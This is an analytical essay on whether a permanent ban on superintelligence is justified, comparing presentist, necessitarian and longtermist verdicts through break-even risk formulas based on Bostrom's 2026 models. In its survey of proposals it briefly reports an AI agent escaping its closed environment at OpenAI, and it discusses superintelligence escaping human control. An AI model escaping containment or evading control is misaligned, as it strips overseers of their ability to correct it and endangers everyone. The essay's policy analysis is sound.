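# Giving Up Superintelligence for Good: Person-Affecting and Longtermist Verdicts

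## The choice, and the two ways of judging it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, from proving theorems to designing drugs to planning a war. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, hoping it would speed up science enormously and bring cures for most diseases, possibly for ageing too. Many researchers, including some of the founders of modern AI, think it could also escape human control and kill everyone. A system capable enough to redesign medicine would be very dangerous if it escaped control, so a government cannot easily get the cures without the danger. It has to decide whether to allow such systems, and when.

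Most of the public argument is about when to build superintelligence, rather than whether to ban it permanently. A pause gives up some years of whatever superintelligence would have brought, while a permanent ban gives up all of it and in return removes the danger for good, provided the ban holds.

People who want to restrict superintelligence do not all define it the same way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they published to accompany the book, defines a superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition depends on ability, not intent, so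 their ban would cover even a perfectly benevolent system if it had the power to do the harm.

A ban on superintelligence could still allow tool AI, which is confined to narrow or closely directed tasks and lacks general autonomous agency. Examples include a program that reads X-rays or one that searches for new battery materials when a chemist asks it to. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release for the Future of Life Institute's campaign, offers "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education as the alternative to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow less. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence, their proposed treaty would also ban steps towards one, including some kinds of research, and put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (the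 H100 is an Nvidia processor for AI work) under international monitoring. How good life could become under a ban therefore depends a great deal on what its drafters allow.

### Four options

It helps to separate four things a government, or a group of governments acting together, might do.

- **Build now.** Developers go ahead as fast as they can, with whatever safety methods they have when the system is ready.
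- **Pause, then build.** Developers stop for a set time, use it to make the system safer, and then go ahead.
- **Pause without an end date.** Developers stop until they meet some condition, such as proof of safety. Nobody promises when that will happen, or that it will.
- **Ban permanently.** Developers stop, and no later discovery about safety counts as a reason to start again.

An open-ended pause and a permanent ban could look identical on any given day, with the same inspectors visiting the same data centres. But a convincing solution to the safety problem would end the pause and leave the ban in place, so under a pause there is a point in paying people to look for one.

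### What the real proposals ask for

AI companies already take short pauses. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help improve later ones. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped its closed environment. Both companies intended to continue afterwards, and OpenAI has since resumed work.

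The best-known call for a longer pause is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. Its signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no end date. They say it should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. They don't commit to lifting it once both conditions are met.

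Supporters have described the request differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, told the institute that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban that would last until developers can deploy the technology safely. All three descriptions can fit the same request, because a conditional prohibition is a ban until its conditions are met.

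The signatories' reasons differ more deeply. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, spoke of what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he expects to get there. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" for it. Anyone who accepts that humanity doesn't need superintelligence has a reason to keep the ban even after the safety problem is solved, when arguments from danger no longer apply. So although the statement itself asks for an open-ended pause, some of its supporters have given reasons that would support a permanent ban equally well.

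The treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares comes closest to a permanent ban as written, since its duration is "unlimited". The parties would meet every three years to review how it works, but changing its main articles would require the consent of every member state, so a single government could keep the prohibition in place even if all the others wanted to end it. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes.

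Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to want the ban to last for ever. The preamble of their draft treaty concerns preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and they mention in their notes that a more ambitious treaty might set out how AI development could eventually continue. They left that out because they thought it would be harder to agree on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares directs, says it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yet a critical Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, quotes a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report in which the institute says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". MIRI wants humanity to build them once it knows how to do so safely.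 The philosopher Nick Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares in the same way, noting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building after a presumably very long delay, with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through it.

Treaties commonly have no expiry date, which tells us little about how long they last. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles for an unlimited time, but the United States left that treaty in 2019. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has unlimited duration, and hardly anyone wants its ban to end. A superintelligence treaty could be abandoned later or kept for good.

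On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a post proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, although their company is trying to build superintelligence, they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They added that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. The post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and does not propose a permanent ban. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and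 Brockman did not specify where the first limit should sit or who would check that companies respect it.

Altman and Brockman ranked never building superintelligence above building it and losing control. Few people would disagree with that, but the actual choice is between never building it and building it with some chance of losing control. Their ranking does not settle how large a chance would be too large.

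None of these proposals explicitly includes a ban that no discovery could end. A permanent ban should still be judged separately, partly because an open-ended pause can become one. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong. People might accept a brief moratorium that then becomes a "de facto permaban", or governments might keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. Even with nobody at fault, a ban that lasts until there is scientific consensus could become permanent, because researchers might never find a method that convinces their colleagues.

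### Weighing a gamble

People usually compare a gamble with a safe option by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For example, a patient with a failing heart will live another 5 years without surgery. Surgery has a 10% chance of killing the patient and otherwise gives them another 20 years. The expected value of surgery is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 years, against 5 years without it, so on this measure the patient should have surgery.

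Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to the heart patient's surgery, though the numbers here are only illustrative. He uses this comparison instead of Russian roulette, which other writers on AI risk have preferred. A person who declines to play Russian roulette stays healthy, but a patient who declines heart surgery still has heart disease. Much of the dispute over a permanent ban is about which of these situations humanity is in, that is, how good things would be without superintelligence.

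Years of life are a natural measure for one patient, but it is much less obvious what to add up for a whole species. The two main answers lead to different sums.

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, so creating extra happy people is not in itself good. The simplest version is presentism, which counts only people alive when the choice is made. A presentist regards human extinction as a disaster because it would kill some eight billion people, not because it would prevent later generations from existing. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) put the loss on such a view at about 40 years of life for each person then living, a harm of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a presentist judging a ban on superintelligence has to ask how many of them superintelligent medicine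 could have saved. The natural unit for these comparisons is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good it is. Bostrom's 2026 models use this standard and imply that it is worth taking risks that many readers will find shockingly high.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future, including on people who may never exist, matter greatly or most in a choice like this. A longtermist considers everything that civilization might become, which could include using the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy in space that a civilization from Earth could in principle reach. The outcome to avoid above all is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom argued in 2003 that safety is worth almost any realistic delay by this standard, but a permanent ban is not a delay. If humanity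 needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential, giving it up for good would itself be an existential catastrophe, although a peaceful one that might go unnoticed. If humanity can achieve that potential without superintelligence, the ban may sacrifice very little of what a longtermist values.

The two standards differ on how much it matters whether a ban is permanent. Hardly anyone alive today would live to see the end of a 150-year pause, so for a presentist it is about as bad as a permanent ban. For a longtermist, 150 years is close to nothing beside the billions of years that galaxies last, and the difference between a long pause and a permanent ban could be the largest in the whole comparison.

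### Break-even risk

Either standard can supply the values for a calculation of the same form. Let *S* be the value of the future if people build superintelligence and it goes well, *C* the value if it ends in catastrophe, and *N* the value if they never build it. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*S* + *pC*. Setting this equal to *N* and solving for *p* gives

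*p*\* = (*S* − *N*) / (*S* − *C*).

This is the break-even risk, the probability of AI catastrophe at which building superintelligence and never building it are equally good. Building has the higher expected value only when the risk is below this level. For the heart patient, *S* is 20, *N* is 5 and *C* is 0, which gives 15/20, or 75%. If a new drug would let the patient live 10 years without surgery, the break-even risk would drop to 50%, even though the operation would be just as dangerous as before. Tool AI could similarly lower the break-even risk by making a future without superintelligence better. If a failed operation could leave the patient in a state worse than death, *C* is negative and the break-even risk falls further.

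The break-even risk does not measure how likely a catastrophe is, so two people who agree that it is 50% may still disagree about the policy because one puts the danger at 5% and the other at 95%. It also compares only two of the four options. A patient who faces an 80% chance of dying in surgery this year should refuse it this year, but that is no reason to refuse for life if a better surgeon may arrive. Likewise, a risk above break-even today counts against building today, but justifying a permanent ban would require showing that never building is also better than waiting and building later, when the risk may be lower.

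To find the break-even risk for superintelligence and decide how far to trust it, we first have to settle whose welfare counts, since person-affecting views differ about people born after the choice. We can then calculate a first figure from the years that people alive today stand to gain or lose. That figure depends on how good their lives would be under a ban, so we also have to estimate what tool AI could add. The longtermist calculation comes next, and for that we need to estimate how far a civilization without superintelligence could spread through space.

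All of this values a gamble at its average outcome, which many sensible people do not do, so we also have to consider risk aversion. The next issue is irreversibility, because a choice that nobody can undo destroys option value, the extra worth of being able to choose later with better information. A permanent ban would also bind people who are not yet born, and they might do the same calculation with their own lives at stake and get a different answer. Governments have official rules for cost-benefit analysis, with their own ways of valuing lives and discounting the future. Finally, arithmetic cannot remove the conflicts between people with different stakes and between moral views, and we have to consider these before we can say which policies the verdicts support.

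## Choosing whose welfare counts

Anyone evaluating a permanent ban on superintelligence must first decide whose welfare counts. Four hypothetical people illustrate the choice. When the government decides whether to impose the ban, Rosa is 60 and has the first signs of Alzheimer's disease, and Tom's mother is six months pregnant with him. Ines will be born in 2090 only if the government bans superintelligence permanently. Karl will be born that year only if developers build superintelligence and it goes well. A longtermist counts all four. Person-affecting views exclude some of them, but differ on which.

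The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the idea behind these views in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On such views, a couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have a child, even if the child would have been happy. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley traces many of these views to two claims. The first, the person-affecting restriction, is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some person. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if Karl had never existed, there would have been no Karl for whom that was worse. Together, these claims imply that adding Karl to the world does not in itself improve it, however wonderful his life would be.

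### Present, necessary and actual people

*Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves's survey of theories about which populations are better than others, describes two alternatives to presentism. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever the government chooses. Actualism counts everyone who ever exists, past, present or future, and ignores people who merely might have existed.

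| | Rosa | Tom | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Yes | No, if a fetus is not yet a person | No | No |
| Necessitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Actualism | Yes | Yes | Only if the ban goes ahead | Only if developers succeed |

We can compare the policies by asking who could complain about each. *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius 2003) discusses Julian Savulescu's suggestion that people have a legitimate complaint when they are worse off than they could have been. Rosa and Tom each have a complaint against the ban if superintelligence would have cured them, and against building it if it kills them. Ines has no complaint against the ban, provided that her life is worth living, because she would not exist without it. Karl has no complaint against the ban either, because he would not exist under it.

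Actualism gives an odder result. Suppose the government adopts the ban, so that Ines becomes an actual person and Karl never does. Greaves assumes, for simplicity, that each view ranks outcomes by the total welfare of the people it counts. Ines has a good life under the ban and no welfare in a world without her, so she and billions of her contemporaries count in favour of the ban. If developers had built superintelligence, Karl and his contemporaries would have counted in favour of building it. Either choice looks right once the government has made it, even if Karl's life would be far better than Ines's. Greaves regards this kind of reversal as unacceptable, because which of two outcomes is better should not depend on which one comes about. Actualism also gives very little guidance to a government that has not yet decided.

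### Why later generations drop out

Necessitarianism gives little protection to the people of 2090. Unless there is a catastrophe, somebody will be alive then whatever the government does now, and that population could be better or worse off, but the government's choice would also change who is in it. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceive a month later they have a different child. A ban on superintelligence would change which jobs people take, where they live, how long they live and whom they meet. After a few generations hardly anyone would have the same parents as in the world without the ban.

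Bostrom wrote in a footnote to his 2003 paper that a person's date of birth does not matter in itself on a person-affecting view, and that effects on future people could count in principle. In practice, any action that significantly affects the future will very likely lead to different people existing, so there will typically be no future person whom it makes better or worse off. He made one exception, for fetuses and fertilized eggs that already exist and may become people. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy with the same structure. The policy slightly harms the 8 billion people alive now and greatly raises welfare from two centuries on, but the trillions who enjoy that welfare would never have existed without it.

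For a choice as large as a permanent ban, presentism and necessitarianism cover almost the same people. Necessitarianism adds children already in the womb, and perhaps those conceived in the first days after the decision, before it has altered anyone's plans. A sum over people alive today is therefore a fair approximation to both. This is useful because Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of presentism, whereas David Heyd has argued for necessitarianism and Peter Singer has discussed it sympathetically.

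It also means that by about 2150, everyone with a complaint against the original ban would be dead, but the ban would still be in force.

This becomes slightly more complicated if the alternative to the permanent ban is a pause that ends in 2100. If the two policies led to the same births until then, Ines would exist under both. She would be ten when the pause ended and might gain a great deal, so she would have a complaint against making the restriction permanent. In practice, a known end date would affect investment and careers long before 2100, so Ines would probably not exist under the pause. But if a government in 2100 could lift the ban and refused, she would be a present person with an ordinary complaint against that refusal. Whether a view counts her therefore depends on which options the evaluator compares and when.

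Many people think there is a mistake here. Parfit's example of two medical programmes, which Arrhenius retells, shows the problem. One programme tests pregnant women for a condition that would give their child a disability, and treats it. The other tests women who intend to conceive, and advises those with a different condition to wait two months until it passes. Either would mean 1,000 fewer children born with the disability, but there is money for only one. The first programme would make particular children better off, while the second would lead to different children being born. Parfit thought the two equally good. If he was right, the low welfare of people in 2090 can still matter even though none of them can complain about a ban.

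Some person-affecting views try to accommodate this. Thornley calls a view "narrow" if it compares only the same person across outcomes, and "wide" if it also pairs different people as counterparts. If a couple can have either a child with a welfare of 100 or a different child with a welfare of 1, a narrow view permits both choices and a wide view requires the first. A wide view can treat Ines as Karl's counterpart and regard her as worse off than she might have been. Every generation under a ban then counts as losing something, and the loss grows as long as the ban lasts.

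Wide person-affecting views count later generations, but that does not automatically make them more cautious about the gamble on superintelligence. If superintelligence kills everyone, Ines has no counterpart, so the loss of her good life still counts for nothing. Suppose that life after a success would be better than life under the ban, and that the evaluator pairs people up separately for success and for catastrophe. The gains from success then extend to every later generation, while the losses from catastrophe are limited to the people alive now. With enough later generations, the break-even risk comes close to 100%. A defender could do the pairing differently, since Thornley notes that how to extend person-affecting views to risky choices remains an open question.

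### Miserable lives

The later lives considered so far have been good, but most people feel differently about creating a life of unrelieved suffering. According to the procreation asymmetry, the happiness a child would have is no reason to create the child, but the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to. Thornley illustrates the asymmetry's appeal with Nikita, who accepts a small loss for existing people to prevent a huge number of awful lives. If the welfare of extra people never counts, Nikita has acted wrongly, which is hard to believe.

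The asymmetry considerably changes the assessment of a permanent ban. If each generation under the ban includes some people whose lives are not worth living, those lives count against it, and their number keeps growing. Whether anything can make up for them depends on the version of the view. On what Thornley calls "very hard" views, nobody may create good lives if doing so also means creating bad ones, while on "hard" views this is permissible if the good lives are good enough. Very hard views therefore give some reason to favour an AI that painlessly kills everyone, since it would prevent all later human misery and a ban would not. Most people would take that as a reason to reject very hard views rather than to favour the AI.

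Superintelligence could also create misery. One commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper argued that it neglected outcomes worse than death, such as a powerful few using obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. An evaluator who accepts the asymmetry has to count all the victims of such a future, including those not yet born, so the distant future matters to them even if they see no value in creating happy people. The asymmetry alone does not settle the choice, because it is unclear which policy would lead to more terrible lives.

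The asymmetry is also hard to justify. Arrhenius points out that the usual argument for ignoring happy extra people applies equally to miserable ones, so the asymmetry needs a different argument. The usual argument is that existence cannot be better for a happy person than non-existence, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. By the same reasoning, existence cannot be worse for a miserable person, because there would have been nobody to be better off.

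### Welfare and preferences

An evaluator who has settled whose interests count still has to decide what those interests are. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Bostrom's paper that ordinary people value things a QALY calculation leaves out, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending and, for some, living in a world they understand. Rosa might care more about her granddaughter growing up than about her own cure.

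Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, was harsher. He compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who does not want to die and is indifferent to killing other people to avoid it, and he remarked that earlier generations would have gambled too. More specifically, he objected that "considerations for existing people", the phrase in the paper's subtitle, are much broader than those people's own welfare, because existing people also care about the future of humanity. He said that caring less about future people than about present ones is drastically different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive ends their days happily.

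Bostrom replied that he was not arguing that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more plausible and complex ethic, and that its implications were worth working out separately, as he had earlier done for the impersonal view. He agreed that people have the preferences Kulveit described, but said that concern for children favours a later launch of superintelligence while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He had suggested in the paper that these concerns might roughly cancel out.

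That answer covers only relatives who are already alive. The mathematician Haggstrom objected in *Full speed ahead!* that he also cares about future generations, and that this concern falls outside Bostrom's analysis. He added that respecting people's preferences would require their informed consent, and proposed that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

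The commenters disagreed about how strongly people care about humanity's future, which is partly an empirical question. Habryka pointed to climate regulation that looks decades ahead and to nuclear waste policies meant to last for centuries. Another commenter replied that birth rates are falling and that political debate is almost entirely about people now living. Bostrom added that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population. None of this evidence is very good. Someone who wants no children may still want humanity to survive, and a small budget for a slow problem does not show how much people would give up to prevent extinction.

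A person's break-even risk is lower if they value humanity's survival as well as their own life. Suppose, using the heart patient's figures, that someone would live 20 more years if superintelligence goes well, 5 under a ban and none in a catastrophe. Under the break-even formula, their break-even risk is 75%. If they also value humanity's survival as much as 10 years of their own life, the two outcomes in which humanity survives are each worth 10 more years, and the break-even risk falls to (30 − 15)/(30 − 0), or 50%. The effect is weaker when the personal gain is larger. For someone who expects superintelligence to give them centuries of extra life, humanity's survival would have to be worth centuries too before it halved the break-even risk.

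Preferences can also count against a ban. Some people want their descendants to settle other planets and may think that this requires superintelligence. A permanent ban would end that hope but a 150-year pause would not, and they can care about the difference today even though they will not live to see either result. Others dislike the idea of biological immortality and would be glad to see it ruled out. An evaluator who counts preferences has to include all of these people, which requires knowing much more about them than their ages and life expectancies.

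In the same thread, a commenter defended person-affecting views against the charge of selfishness. The commenter wrote that some people who sincerely hold these views devote much of their lives to helping others, and that creating new happy people is not obviously the altruistic thing to do while others are suffering. The commenter also thought Kulveit's criticism was fairer than Habryka's, which seems right. A presentist who gives equal weight to eight billion strangers is not being selfish, but still needs a reason to count only the strangers' welfare and not their other wishes.

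### Should possible people count?

One argument for leaving out possible people is that counting them can justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation could use the money to save a child, who would live another 70 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative could use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 100 quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 10 lives, or 700 years, on average, so maximising expected welfare would mean letting the child die. The same reasoning could require everyone alive to accept lives barely worth living to raise the chance of a long and splendid future by less than one in a million. A person-affecting view avoids both conclusions because it gives people who may never exist no claim on those who do. Its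 defenders also say that the alternative treats people as containers, valuable only for the welfare they hold.

However, views that leave some people out give implausible verdicts whenever those people have a lot at stake. Greaves's example for presentism compares a future in which everyone born later lives in bliss with one in which they live in hell. In the case of a ban, a presentist would have to regard a treaty that leads to a thriving civilization in 2200 as no better than one whose inspectors have by then become a brutal world tyranny. Arrhenius describes an energy policy that slightly benefits people alive now but brings misery to later people who would not otherwise exist. The alternative would have led to different people with very good lives. A view that ignores everyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes has to recommend the policy. Accepting the asymmetry avoids this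 result, but not if the later lives are barely worth living instead of miserable.

Such a view can even go round in circles. Arrhenius takes three groups of equal size and three outcomes, each containing two of the groups:

| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 10 | 5 | absent |
| Outcome B | absent | 10 | 5 |
| Outcome C | 5 | absent | 10 |

Only group Y exists in both A and B, and it does better in B, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C. A government that compared a ban, a pause and immediate development in this way could find that each was worse than one of the others. Some philosophers avoid this cycle by saying that outcomes with different people can't be compared. But nearly every large policy changes who exists, so we could then say almost nothing about which policies are better.

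*Against person affecting views* (2009) replies to the demand that every loss be a loss for somebody. It agrees that people who never exist cannot suffer from their absence, but proposes that when we lament a worse future we lament a loss to the world as a whole, which does exist. Those who hold the person-affecting restriction will not accept this, since it asserts what they deny. In *A non identity dilemma for person affecting views*, Thornley acknowledges that the most famous argument against these views has a similar weakness, because it relies on premises that their defenders have been happy to reject. He therefore uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into several to argue that person-affecting views either run into versions of the problems they were meant to avoid or stop being person-affecting in spirit.

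Ranking populations by total welfare, regardless of who exists, implies Parfit's repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some vastly larger population would be better even though every life in it is barely worth living. Greaves reports several proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy all the conditions that most people find compelling. Evaluators who count only present people and those who count every possible person must each give up something that seems obviously true, so a convincing counterexample to one view does not establish the other.

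## Calculating the verdict for people alive today

Presentism gives the shortest calculation. Bostrom's 2026 paper begins with two options, building superintelligence immediately and never building it. If nobody ever builds it, the average person has 40 years left. If developers build it now and it goes well, the average person has 1,400 years left. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. The break-even risk is therefore

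*p*\* = (1,400 − 40) / (1,400 − 0) = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a risk of 97%, people have a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years. That averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have under a permanent ban.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result. The 1,400 years is how long people would live if they stopped ageing. In developed countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the average person would live for roughly another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Half of people would still be alive after 970 years.

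The break-even risk can be very high even if neither figure is accurate. If people had 700 years left with superintelligence instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would still be 94%. When a reader complained that 1,400 looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that building superintelligence could raise life expectancy even at high risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite.

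Bostrom does not appear to have revised the paper. He released it in February 2026 as version 1.0, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an October paper on how fast to develop AI, still cites that version. In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported an estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years. In the copy of version 1.0 on his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if developers build superintelligence reasonably soon, but in the other public copy, on LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible".

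### A smaller gain

The general version of the formula uses death rates. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance after a success. If the chance is 1 in 40 every year, a person lives another 40 years on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. So *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Building now gives people more QALYs than a ban if the risk is below

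1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after a success is as good as life now, the break-even risk is the same 97%. If it is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 98.6%, which hardly matters because it is already so high.

Quality of life matters much more when the gain in years is small. Bostrom considers a case in which superintelligence succeeds but leaves ageing untreated and raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if life is also twice as good, and to 93% if it is ten times as good. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could stop ageing might still accept a large risk, but only if they expect it to improve life enormously in other ways.

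### Discounting later years

The 97% figure weights a year of life in the thirtieth century the same as next year. Many people care less about benefits the later they come. When the delay itself is the only reason, economists call this pure time preference and represent it with a yearly discount rate. This is separate from the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, which the death rates already cover.

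With a discount rate *ρ*, a life with a constant yearly death rate *m* is worth 1/(*m* + *ρ*) discounted years. At 3%, life under a ban is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and life after a success is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. The second figure is now less than double the first, and the break-even risk falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, about 44%. If life after a success is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to about 72%.

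Bostrom uses 1.5%, 3% and 5% as low, medium and high rates. With his death rates, they give these break-even risks:

| Discount rate | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 93% |

Discounting also makes the length of a rejuvenated life almost irrelevant. At a 3% discount rate, even an endless life is worth only 33.3 discounted years, so assuming a billion years instead of 1,400 would raise the break-even risk by about one percentage point.

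The discount rate is therefore one of the main things a presentist's verdict depends on, and choosing it is partly an ethical decision. A 20-year-old who discounts at 3% counts a year of life at 80 as worth about a sixth of a year now. People often neglect their own old age, but they tend to value those years highly once they reach them. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The top row of the table applies to anyone who thinks a year of life is equally valuable whenever it comes.

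### Waiting for safer AI

The comparison so far has been between a permanent ban and building immediately, but developers could also wait until superintelligence is safer. Every year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some people die who might otherwise have lived to benefit.

Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same percentage each year. If it falls by 10% a year, the equivalent continuous rate *r* is −ln(1 − 0.1), or about 0.105, and the risk after *t* years is *p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The share of today's people still alive is *A*(*t*) = e^(−*m*₀*t*). If developers build superintelligence after *t* years, the average person can expect

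*E*(*t*) = (1 − *A*(*t*)) / *m*₀ + *A*(*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁

more years of life. The first term covers the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share who survive until then by the chance of success and by 1,400 years. *E*(*t*) is highest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

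Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The formula gives a best wait of about 9.4 years, by which time the risk is down to 19%. At the start, another year of safety work removes about 5 percentage points of risk. About 2.5% of people die in that year, but they had only a 50% chance of benefiting, so the loss is equivalent to 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the gain and the loss are both about 2 points, and the loss from waiting any longer exceeds the gain.

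In the model, it is best to build once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which is 19% here. The starting risk affects how long this takes but not the threshold. Because the risk falls over time, people who reran the calculation every year would get a shorter wait each time. One commenter worried that they would always get the answer "wait three more years" and never build anything, which would happen if the risk stayed the same.

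Bostrom lists a 2021 model by Binder as a forerunner of his own. It weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk to humanity from other dangers before the launch. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing at the same percentage rate as humanity's chance of surviving until then is shrinking. Bostrom's model has the same trade-off but counts the deaths of individuals rather than the extinction of humanity. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, a planner who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until AI risk is below 1%. A presentist would launch at 19%, because individuals face a much higher yearly risk of death than humanity does.

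Discounting and quality of life also affect the best wait. In the 50% example, a 3% discount rate lengthens it from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the centuries at stake count for less. If life after a success is also twice as good, the best wait at 3% is 6.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. Discounting can therefore make a ban better than building today while also shortening the best pause.

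A commenter who rebuilt the model found one misprint in the Bostrom table of waiting times, which gave 14.3 years instead of 31.4. The commenter also calculated how much life expectancy people would lose by being more cautious. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months, and people can expect 1,120 more years of life. Giving up a tenth of that would allow them to wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Someone who cares even moderately about humanity's survival, as well as their own, might prefer the longer wait.

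Safety work might also go faster once there is a finished system to study. In a later model, Bostrom assumes risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after superintelligence is ready, then 25% a year for a year, then more slowly, and finally 2% a year indefinitely. He also includes a 3% discount rate, a doubling of quality of life and a mild preference for safer gambles. If superintelligence is ready today with a 50% risk, the best pause is between 1.3 and 4.1 years, depending on the rate of progress in the third period. Even with a 99% risk, it is 6.3 years. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the system quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. A permanent ban is never the best policy in this version, largely because he assumes safety research never stops making progress.

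### When never building is best

The formula for *E*(*t*) shows exactly what a presentist would have to believe to prefer a permanent ban to every pause. Subtracting the 40 years that people would have under a ban leaves

*E*(*t*) − 40 = *A*(*t*) × [1,400 × (1 − *p*(*t*)) − 40].

The advantage of a pause over a permanent ban is the share of people still alive when the pause ends, multiplied by what they then gain on average. This is positive whenever the risk at the end of the pause is below 97%, so a permanent ban is best only if the risk never falls below that level.

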